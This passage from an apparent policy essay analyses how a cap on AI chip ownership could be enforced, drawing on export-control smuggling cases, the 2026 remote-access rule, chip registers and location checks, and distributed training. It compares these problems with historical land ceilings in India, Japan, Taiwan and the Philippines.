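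Server assemblers also make a cap harder to enforce, because they may not be the ones who use the chips they buy. New Matrix, for example, was not necessarily going to use its chips. If a cap counts chips only toward the assembler's limit, another company can buy up to its own limit directly and then get more by buying finished servers from the assembler. A workable cap would have to count chips toward the final user's limit, and the assembler would have to report each sale.

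### Smuggling cases

Other buyers avoided licences entirely. Federal prosecutors have brought several cases since mid-2025. The table shows where each case stood when the Justice Department announced it.

| Announced | Place | What prosecutors alleged | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | California | Exports worth tens of millions of dollars | Two people charged |
| November 2025 | Florida | 400 older A100 chips exported, and two further shipments stopped | Four people charged |
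| December 2025 | Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | One company and its owner had pleaded guilty; others charged |
| March 2026 | New York | About $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia as part of a plan to divert them to China | Three people charged |

Several of these cases involved small companies that were cheap shells of the kind the sceptics' first premise describes. The California company was founded in 2022, shortly after the United States first restricted the chips. In Florida, prosecutors said one company presented itself as a property business but had never done any work in property. The Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner admitted their part in October 2025, and the government said it had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the wider investigation.

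The total amount of smuggling is uncertain, so it is unclear what share of it the cases represent. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. At $30,000 each, they would be worth about $22 billion to $30 billion.

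The four cases add up to roughly $2.7 billion, or about a tenth of that. This is only a crude guide to p, the chance that officials discover a scheme, because not all the servers in the New York case necessarily reached China and investigators may still bring charges over shipments made years ago. But a tenth is well below the one-in-three chance that, in the earlier table, would deter evasion if the fine were twice the value of the hidden chips.

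American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. But the table's 33 percent threshold also depends on the state seizing the hidden chips, which it can't do once they are in China. Without seizure, and with the same cost of proxies, the chance of discovery has to exceed about 49 percent.

American courts usually cannot reach the buyer in China, so the penalties fall on the middlemen. They may be easier to deter, because they keep only part of the value. If a middleman earns 10 percent of the value of each shipment, a fine of twice the shipment's value makes the trade unprofitable when the chance of discovery is above 5 percent, provided he can pay. A shell company with an empty bank account cannot, which is one reason prison matters more here than fines. Willful violations carry prison sentences of up to twenty years.

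Under a domestic compute cap, the US government could act against the real owner. If an American company held its excess chips through a subsidiary in Ohio, the government could seize the chips, fine the company and prosecute its executives. Evidence from smuggling to China therefore overstates how hard it would be to enforce a cap on American companies, at least as long as they keep their chips in the United States.

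### Megaspeed

The largest suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and writes that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed.

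At $30,000 each, the $12 billion would have bought 400,000 chips, more than five times the limit per company that officials discussed in March. The true number is probably smaller, because some of the money would have gone to servers and networking equipment.

Stan calls the company Singaporean, and Johnson calls it Chinese. The difference affects when it needed a licence for these chips. A company whose ultimate parent is in China has needed one since November 2023, wherever it is located, while a company that is really Singaporean needed none until November 2026. To judge whether an export was lawful, officials must first establish who controls the buyer, and they may be doing so after the chips have left.

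Megaspeed's case also involves two separate suspicions, that it moved restricted chips into China without a licence and that it kept chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers. The first was illegal throughout. But BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network did not fall under the export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. On that reading, a Chinese developer could lawfully rent remote access to chips it could not lawfully buy.

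### The rule on rented compute

The administration closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

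"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

Without a licence, a foreign data centre could rent Alibaba about 571 of the fastest chips covered by the January rule, which have a total processing performance (TPP) just under 21,000. The US government had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba inside China, more than 100 times as many.

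| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving such customers must have a licence or risk losing future supplies |

If a data centre starts to provide significant compute to a Chinese-owned company after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if someone else imported the chips. The rule also covers "direct or indirect" access, so it still applies when the Chinese company gets access through an intermediary that rents the chips.

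Aggregation rules apply to sites as well as companies. Morrison Foerster explains that officials add up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Someone who divides a cluster of 3,000 chips among five buildings but runs it as one machine is still over the threshold.

The limit does not add together chips at sites that are truly separate, so a Chinese company could in principle rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, which would link the sites. Answering customers' questions with a finished model is easier to divide, since each question can go to a different site. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and run their models abroad, according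 to AIAIAI.FYI. This kind of limit therefore restricts large training runs more than total use, and a company could still serve a very large number of customers.

The ownership test depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. This is simpler than tracing percentages through a chain of companies, and it covers ordinary foreign subsidiaries. An owner can try to avoid it by moving the headquarters or by splitting off a foreign business with no parent. Sellers and data centres must look for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries, so they should at least question such a company, although they also want its business.

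The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shopper or a social media user sees next. BIS argues that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips as a chatbot, so a company with 5,000 chips for recommendations could use some of them for other work. When Indian landowners gained from classifying ordinary land as orchard, officials could check by visiting the land, but checking this exemption requires knowing what software the chips are running.

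A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. This exemption favours American cloud companies over local competitors. That would be odd for a cap meant to spread power, but it does not conflict with the aim of restraining China.

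The government also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. This extends the penalty from the proxy to the country where the proxy is registered. It may work against a small country that depends on American trade, and it gives foreign governments a reason to check companies that BIS could never visit.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. This suggests large providers expect enforcement, at least in the first weeks. It also gives some idea of how much computing Chinese companies had planned to rent while the limits applied only to physical chips.

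The legality of some past rentals is now in dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about whether earlier deployments were legal "contestable", and data centre owners who relied on the 2009 opinion will presumably contest them. A law that counted rented chips as part of a customer's holdings from the start would avoid this problem.

### Who does the checking

BIS has a small budget for this work. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. That money has to pay for controls on every kind of sensitive export, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees in 2025, and only some of them worked in enforcement. One export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes four of the five countries in the November rule.

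The 879,868 approved chips would cost about $26 billion at $30,000 each. The bureau's whole budget for 2026 is less than 1 percent of that. Administering Japan's land reform, by contrast, cost about as much as the land. A chip register would need far fewer people than the land reform did, because there are fewer sellers and sites to inspect, but the comparison suggests that the United States has spent little on finding out who is buying the chips.

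BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 licence applications a year and assumed that an applicant would need roughly half an hour to submit each one. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but checking an applicant like New Matrix means reading Chinese company records, tracing the owner's other businesses and sending someone to the address.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the November rule, according to BIS's announcement. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen this happen before. Other departments can supply lawyers and political support for a stricter rule, but BIS still has to process the licences. Unless chips report their own location, BIS officers or their foreign counterparts also have to go to the data centres and count the chips.

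Much of the checking therefore falls to companies. Exporters must investigate data centres, data centres must investigate customers, and both risk penalties if they ignore warning signs. This multiplies the number of people checking, as tenants did in Japan. But data centres have less incentive to report than those tenants, who gained land by reporting their landlords. A data centre that reports a customer loses that customer's rent. In the New Matrix case, the people who went to the building were journalists, who had nothing to gain from the sale.

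## Is compute easier to count than land?

American officials have had trouble finding out who buys AI chips and where the chips end up. Officials who enforced land ceilings had trouble finding out who owned the land, but not where it was, because land doesn't move. The table compares farmland and AI chips on seven points that affect how easily a state can enforce a cap.

| Point | Farmland | AI chips | Easier to cap |
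|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Anyone walking past can see it | Large data centres are conspicuous, small sites are not | Land |
| Mobility | None | A truck or plane can take them across a border | Land |
| Lifespan | Permanent, so owners hold nearly all of it before the law | A few years, so most of the stock soon postdates the law | Chips |
| Suppliers | None | A handful | Chips |
| Dividing and recombining | Easy to split on paper, hard to farm as one when scattered | Easy to split, and scattered chips can work together over a network | Land |
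| Renting | The tenant has to be there | The customer can be abroad, and can change every hour | Land |
| Rightful recipient on the spot | Usually a tenant who already farms it | Rarely, since customers lack the building, power and engineers | Land |

Land is easier to count on most of these points, but the two that favour chips matter a lot, because most of the chips a compute cap would govern may not exist yet. If the number in use doubled every year, chips sold after the law took effect would make up half the total after one year and three-quarters after two, even if no old chip wore out. A state that recorded every new sale would soon have a record of most chips without a survey like Taiwan's.

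Hardware failures also complicate the count. Meta had 419 in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). At that rate, an owner of 100,000 chips would have about 17,000 failures a year. Owners would probably repair most of them, but officials would need proof that any chip reported as scrapped no longer works.

### Why chips look easier

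Sastry, Heim and Belfield first made this case in full in 2024. They describe compute as detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than small ones. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts a chip, 100,000 H100s draw 150 to 200 megawatts. Rahman accepts that nobody can hide the largest data centres, because satellites can photograph them and officials can monitor the power grid. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as three or four electric cars charging at home.

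Excludable means a supplier can refuse a buyer. Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working unless the authorities periodically renew a licence, which would let a state enforce a cap without seizing anything. Rahman says no current hardware has this feature.

A cap on compute needs a unit, and counting chips ignores differences in their speed. According to Rahman's paper, a chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, against 0.99 × 10¹⁵ for an H100. A cap of 100,000 chips would therefore let an owner of GB200 chips hold the equivalent of 227,000 H100s. Legislators could cap operations per second instead, much as Uttar Pradesh counted 1.5 acres of unirrigated land as one acre of irrigated land. Inspectors can test a chip's speed, whereas Indian officials had to rely on village registers to tell them which fields had water.

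The supply chain is the strongest evidence that compute is easier to count than land. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges that governments could track new chips considerably more easily than chips already sold, because a few factories make nearly all new chips. He recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering those buyers towards remote access, which would keep chips in a small number of large data centres. That would make the chips easy to count but leave them with a few large owners, so a government that wants to spread ownership can't follow the advice in full.

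### How a register and location checks would work

Rahman recommends a register in which owners must report every chip they hold, transfer or scrap, along with checks on where the chips are. A version adapted to a cap per owner could work in five steps.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity that is hard to copy, and reports the first buyer.
2. Each owner reports later sales and chips that have failed.
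3. The chip regularly answers signals from trusted servers, which shows roughly where it is.
4. Inspectors visit some sites without warning and compare what they find with the register.
5. Officials add up the chips of each beneficial owner across all sites.

The first four steps produce a list of chips and their locations, like a land register that lists plots by village. Officials need the fifth step, which requires ownership information that no chip can supply, to know who is over the cap.

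The location check relies on the speed of light. If a server sends a signal and the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. A chip in Beijing could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 30 milliseconds, however good its connection. An owner can delay the reply and make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone has copied the chip's identity.

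Signals in real networks travel more slowly and less directly than light in a vacuum. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to distinguish two companies' data centres in the same suburb.

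Nvidia has had a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, since 2025. It infers location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool, and that the tool's records feed BIS audits. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, possibly less than half the number in Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre that Anthropic rents.

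A location check that owners can switch off proves little about the chips that stop reporting. Barnett therefore wants new chips that work only while they report their location. Such a rule would not cover older chips, and Rahman expects this gap to last as long as those chips do. A single training run can also mix old, unregistered chips with new ones. Landowners acted before the ceilings took effect, and Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. Companies expecting a cap could do the same.

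### Where the Chip Security Act stands

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but it had not done so by 4 December.

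The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as methods the department could choose. Company statements would be the weakest, since owners would be reporting on themselves. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text asks only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows the date can move chips out before the inspectors arrive.

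In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia's announcement in November supports his account, at least for the simpler kinds of check.

Even the strictest version of the act would do little to help enforce a cap on American owners. The committee's text covers exported chips and chips moved within a foreign country, but most AI chips are in American data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, wants exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to", but enforcing a cap per owner also requires knowing which company controls each chip.

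### One training run on many sites

Chips in forty buildings can work on a single model if a network connects them, even if each building has a different owner. Plots of land in forty villages don't combine this way. A landlord who owns them all still needs workers in every village, and no plot yields more because he owns the others.

Training normally needs very fast connections, because the chips exchange results after every step. In distributed training, each site keeps its own copy of the model, trains it for many steps and only then averages its results with those of the other sites. Rahman modelled how far a well-funded developer could get this way without registering any site. The model takes its threshold from the strictest proposal Rahman found, a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues in 2025 that would register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It assumes ordinary broadband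 and about two years of training. In simplified form,

useful compute = operations performed × η × χ

The first factor, η, is the share of the work that survives being split up, and it combines several losses:

- The copies drift apart between exchanges. With 50 steps between exchanges, this costs a model of 250 billion parameters about 9 percent.
- The sites compress what they send, which costs about 1 percent.
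- Averaging many copies wastes effort, which costs between 10 and 85 percent and is usually the largest loss.
- If several sites have to share one copy of a large model, compressing the data they pass between them costs more.

The second factor, χ, is a penalty for training a model that is too small for the compute used, since a small site lacks the memory for a larger model. The table gives Rahman's cheapest configurations. Its first column shows operations after the losses in η but before the penalty χ.

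| Operations reached | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute that would give the same quality in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵, and a California law does so above 10²⁶. Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed all three thresholds with unregistered hardware.

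At the top of the range, however, most of the hardware is wasted. In the 10²⁴ configuration, each chip performs about 5 × 10²² operations over the two years before losses, so one cluster could reach 10²⁶ with about 2,000 chips. The scattered version needs about 75,000 of the same chips, nearly forty times as many. Even then, its model is only as good as one a single cluster could produce with a fifth of that compute.

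The estimates are also least certain there. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman estimated the main losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text to train on and can keep the project secret for two years. But methods are improving. A 2026 run compressed its data about nine times as much as Rahman had first assumed, with little loss of quality.

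An owner who evades a cap through proxies would be better placed than Rahman's developer, because each proxy could lawfully hold tens of thousands of chips in one place and pay for fast links. Rahman notes that costs rise much more slowly when the sites are larger. Sevilla and Troynikov, in a 2025 analysis that Rahman cites, found it technically feasible to join 23 large data centres along 4,800 kilometres of fibre for one training run. The American rule on rented compute counts linked data centres together, so it could in principle cover such an arrangement, but sites that exchange little data are harder to recognise as linked.

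Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against companies and other non-state developers, how well they would work against governments, and how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Burden | Rahman recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
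| Registering sites by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The memory rule would require registration of any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates it would force a developer to run about five times as many sites to reach the same model quality and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ run by half. More sites also mean more purchases, more staff and more chances for someone to reveal the evasion.

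A register works better against scattered chips than one would expect from Rahman's costs alone. Scattering chips across sites lets a developer stay under a limit on the size of each site, but the developer then needs more chips in total. If officials count every chip an owner has, wherever it is, scattering makes it harder for the owner to stay under a cap.

### Hidden clusters and hidden commanders

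Satellite pictures, location checks and inspections can help officials find a hidden cluster, but they don't show who controls it. In the earlier example, a company capped at 75,000 chips used three proxies to control 300,000. All of those chips could be on the register, in the right place and open to inspectors, and the register would still list four owners, each at the limit.

Land ceilings often failed at this second task, identifying the real owner, even though officials could see a benami field (one held in another person's name) as easily as any other. Compute's clearest advantage over land is therefore in locating and counting the asset, which land officials already found easier.

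The people who command compute are in one respect harder to identify than landlords were. Villagers could see who ploughed a field and who collected the rent, but someone standing beside a rack of servers can't see whose work it is running, and an hour later it may be running someone else's.

Officials can instead use paperwork, such as electricity bills and lists of who holds the administrators' passwords. Large companies keep such records, just as Escorts Farms kept the board minutes that helped expose it. Monitoring built into chips might eventually distinguish training from answering customers' questions, although Barnett says these tools still have to advance beyond prototypes. Even a perfect monitor would identify the type of work but not who ordered it.

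Employees could partly take the place of Japan's tenants. The American programme that Rahman cites as a model pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting chip export violations. If breaking a compute cap carried the $13.5 billion fine from the earlier example, the smallest reward at those rates would be $1.35 billion.

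The formula for Japanese tenants roughly illustrates the effect. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. With forty such people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 33 percent, the level at which that fine made evasion unprofitable. With ten, it is less than 10 percent. Rahman's developer would need staff at hundreds or thousands of sites, while a company with three loyal subsidiaries might need to tell only a few executives and lawyers. Whistleblowers are therefore a weaker protection against nominees than against scattered clusters.

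### A fixed limit allows more each year

Crop yields rise slowly, so an 18-acre ceiling means much the same from one year to the next. Compute limits age faster, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Estimates cited by Barnett range from threefold to sixtyfold. If g is the yearly gain, a limit of 10²⁶ operations after t years allows what would have taken

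10²⁶ × gᵗ

operations when the law passed.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 60 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |

At the sixfold rate, a model that needs ten times the limit today would fit under it in about fifteen months.

A limit of 10²⁶ would already be loose. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far less and that people tend to overestimate the figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The totals include reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cautions that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers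 only "most" models.

A cap on chips limits capability even less. At 40 percent of full speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so a company capped at that many chips could train a dozen models a year, each using that much compute.

Legislators could tighten the limit as methods improve. To keep capability constant at the sixfold rate, they would have to lower a limit of 10²⁶ to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Rahman estimates that seven unregistered sites costing $6.3 million could slightly exceed that two-year limit. A cap of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 2,800 after two years. The company with 300,000 chips would then need more than a hundred proxies instead of two, which would make its scheme harder to keep secret. But the lower cap would also affect many universities and ordinary businesses, and officials would have to check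 them all.

Efficiency gains directly undermine a safety cap, because the law then permits models it was meant to prevent. If a cap is meant to spread power, gains that everyone shares are less of a problem, because they leave owners' relative positions unchanged. But gains that one company keeps secret give it an advantage that no register of chips would show. A developer whose methods are a year ahead can do with 100,000 chips what its rivals would need 600,000 to match.

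### Capping capability instead

A limit on measured capability would not loosen in this way, and founding a subsidiary would not entitle a company to a stronger model. But officials would have to test every model that matters, including unreleased ones. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, so testers who saw only public models would have underestimated what Anthropic had.

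Copying is a more serious difficulty, because a developer that gives up a model may keep other copies, whereas a landlord cannot keep land the state has taken. Barnett puts the largest open models, which anyone may download, at about one terabyte each. At the average American download speed of 310 megabits a second, downloading one would take about seven hours. Training also leaves many copies, because developers spread a model across machines and save it repeatedly. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so a company ordered to give up a model above the cap could not prove that it had complied.

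A cap on chips also wouldn't contain copies of a trained model. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, according to Barnett, so a proxy could run a copy with far fewer chips than any plausible cap would allow. He therefore argues that governments should stop dangerous models before they are trained, because controlling every machine that could run one would be much harder.

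Distillation lets a developer reproduce part of a stronger model's ability without copying the model. The developer trains a second model on the first one's answers, usually with much less compute. The two models have different weights, so officials searching for copies would not recognise that the second was derived from the first. They could still use a capability test to check whether it exceeded the limit, but only if they knew it existed and who had it.

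A capability cap also doesn't limit how much a company can use a permitted model. If two companies ran the same model, one on 10,000 chips and the other on a million, the second could do a hundred times as much work. Limiting that advantage would still require a cap on compute.

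## Would a cap that held spread power?

If every owner obeyed a cap on chips and nobody used a proxy, a country with S chips and a cap of C would have at least S/C owners. With six million chips and a cap of one million, that means at least six. But all six could still run the same model, borrow from the same bank or depend on the same ministry for contracts. Land reform offers some evidence of how output and the distribution of power change when a government actually breaks up holdings.

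### What smaller farms produced

*Land Reform and Productivity* (Adamopoulos and Restuccia, 2020) studies the Philippines' five-hectare land ceiling with a model fitted to data on Philippine farms from before the reform. In the model, people differ in skill, decide whether to farm and choose between techniques. Imposing the ceiling there reduced average farm size by 34 percent and agricultural productivity by 17 percent. Land moved from more skilled farmers to less skilled ones, and smaller farms gave people less reason to adopt better techniques.

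Much of this loss arose because the government chose who received the surplus land and banned them from transferring it. When Adamopoulos and Restuccia let a market allocate the surplus instead, the effects were about a third as large, roughly 11 percent for farm size and 6 percent for productivity. A compute cap would probably cause a smaller loss if owners had to sell their excess chips to any buyer below the cap than if officials picked the recipients.

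These figures describe a simulated ceiling, and the real one had gaps, such as the share option that kept Hacienda Luisita whole.

Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, estimated the reform's effects by comparing about 250 townships before and after it. A simple comparison would mislead, because the townships where the state redistributed the most land already differed from the rest. For the sale of public land, Kim and Wang therefore used the share of each township's land that Japanese owners had held in 1941. For the break-up of private estates, they compared townships with a lot of land in estates of three to five hectares, just above the usual limit, with townships that had more land in estates just below it.

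| Effect in the average township | Sale of public land | Break-up of private estates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of farmland moved | 8% | 16% |
| Households that owned all their land | up 7 points | up 24 points |
| Size of the median farm | little change | down 0.3 hectares |
| Rice yield | up 6% | no detectable change |
| Employment | more people stayed in farming | more women worked in factories |

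The sale of public land raised yields, probably because it freed farmers from growing sugar cane for a state company and let them plant a second crop of rice. The break-up of estates spread ownership much further, but it left the median farm at about 0.2 hectares. At average yields, a farm that size produced 480 kilograms of rice a year, less than one adult needs to live on. Kim and Wang could not estimate the causal effect of the limit on rents, which was the first phase.

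Even the sale of public land explains only about a sixth of the growth in rice yields in the 1950s. Farmers also nearly doubled their use of chemical fertiliser in that decade and adopted better rice varieties, and these changes probably mattered more. The study has no township figures for sugar, an important export. It also measures local effects, so it can't rule out that the reform helped the national economy in other ways.

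Farms shrank, which is odd because most buyers received fields they already worked. Joint ownership may explain part of this. Nearly 100,000 of the roughly 144,000 chia (a chia is slightly less than a hectare) that the state broke up came from about 87,000 joint owners, or little more than one chia each. Many held the land through family networks or religious groups, and dividing it may have left small, irregular plots. So a ceiling aimed at large landlords took most of its land from people who individually owned little. A compute cap could make the same mistake if it counted a consortium of forty universities as one large owner.

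Japan's record is similar to that of Taiwan's last phase. In the seminar notes *耕作権の強化と農業生産性*, 有本 (2010) reports that agricultural productivity did not grow significantly faster in prefectures with more tenancy before the war, where the reform changed the most.

The Philippine and East Asian results are consistent if we distinguish owning land from operating it. In Japan most of the land changed owners but kept the same farmers, while in the Philippine model the farms themselves become smaller. For compute, this suggests transferring whole data centres to new owners and leaving each one running as before.

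### Does AI reward size more than farming?

A farmer who doubles his land needs roughly twice the seed and labour. An AI developer pays to train a model once and can then use it to answer any number of questions. If F is the cost of training, v the cost of running the model for one answer and q the number of answers, then

average cost = F/q + v

Ten developers who each train their own model pay the fixed cost of training, F, ten times. This is one reason Narechania and Sitaraman think machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly.

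Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has two million chips and a developer needs 100,000 of them in constant use to keep its model competitive.

| Cap | Owners | Chips for training | Chips left for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100,000 | 1,900,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 200,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 2,000,000 | 0 |

Under a cap of one million, customers get about 5 percent less capacity than they would under a single owner. Under a cap of 200,000, they get almost 50 percent less, because each of the ten owners trains its own model. The owners could avoid this duplication by sharing one model, but nine of them would then depend on whoever trained it.

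Some of that duplication is useful, since ten developers may try different methods. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the present concentration may hold back innovation. The amount of compute a competitive developer needs is also uncertain. By the earlier calculation, 100,000 H100s would be more than enough for most training runs, but developers also use compute for experiments, and a company with more compute may find better methods first. A legislator who wants several independent developers would have to set the cap at several times what one developer needs, and revise the cap as that amount changes.

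### Where the landlords went

All three East Asian reforms ended the landlords' control of the countryside. Shin concludes that even South Korea's reform, which fell well short of its target, abolished the old system of absentee landlords. Whether power spread depends on who replaced the landlords.

Land reform in Taiwan turned tenants into owners, but the Nationalist Party, which had governed the island since 1945, kept control of the state. In February 1947, after its troops fired into a crowd, people across the island rose against it. The government killed thousands in putting down the revolt and imposed martial law for forty years. Kim and Wang explain that the party needed supporters in the villages because it had lost mainland China partly when peasants turned against it, and because the leaders of the 1947 uprising came from Taiwan's urban elite. They suggest that the party might not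 have survived without the rural base that land reform gave it, though they cannot test this.

Taiwan Today, a government magazine, gave a more favourable account in the early 1960s, reporting that 35,413 farmers had won elected positions over the previous decade, including directorships of farmers' associations. This was a real change for former tenants, but the associations also carried out the government's farm policy and supplied credit and fertiliser, and a farmer could help run his local branch without gaining any say over who governed Taiwan.

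The magazine also reported that most former landlords had become merchants and industrialists. Its example was Hung Yuan of Tainan, who sold 30 hectares to the state, went into business with the payment and earned more from textiles than he had from land. He was probably not typical, since Kim and Wang cite research finding that established local elites, not the compensated landlords, dominated the boards of the companies whose shares landlords had received. Families that already had influence seem to have moved into industry more easily than those that had only land.

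Wealth also concentrated again in Japan and South Korea. The American occupation of Japan broke up the zaibatsu, family-controlled industrial groups, around the time it redistributed land. By the end of the 1950s, many former zaibatsu companies had regrouped around banks and held one another's shares. Japan's new owner-farmers became reliable voters for the Liberal Democratic Party, which governed continuously from 1955 to 1993. In South Korea, generals took power in 1961 and steered cheap credit to a few family-owned groups, including Samsung and Hyundai.

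Critics can therefore argue that land reform strengthened the state and cleared the way for a new elite. Defenders can answer that Taiwan and South Korea became democracies from the late 1980s, with no landlord class to block the change. *Land Reform and Structural Transformation*, a thesis on all three countries, credits the reforms with keeping asset inequality low. Neither side can isolate the effect of land reform from those of rapid growth, American pressure and the Cold War. But the history does show that a limit on one asset leaves owners free to accumulate others. Landowners who could no longer buy more land could invest in factories, and a company at its limit for chips could put its money into data, researchers or robots.

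### The office that enforces the cap

An effective cap would give power to the office that enforces it, because its staff would decide which companies count as one owner. In the earlier example of a cloud company and a lab, that decision alone determined whether anyone was over the cap. If officials could make such decisions quietly, they could reward a friendly company or threaten a hostile one without imposing a fine.

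If the office also distributed the surplus, it could create new owners who owed their position to it. West Bengal's local politicians may have used undistributed land in this way. A country could go from three powerful AI companies to fifteen weaker ones that all need the same official's approval, which might leave power more concentrated than before.

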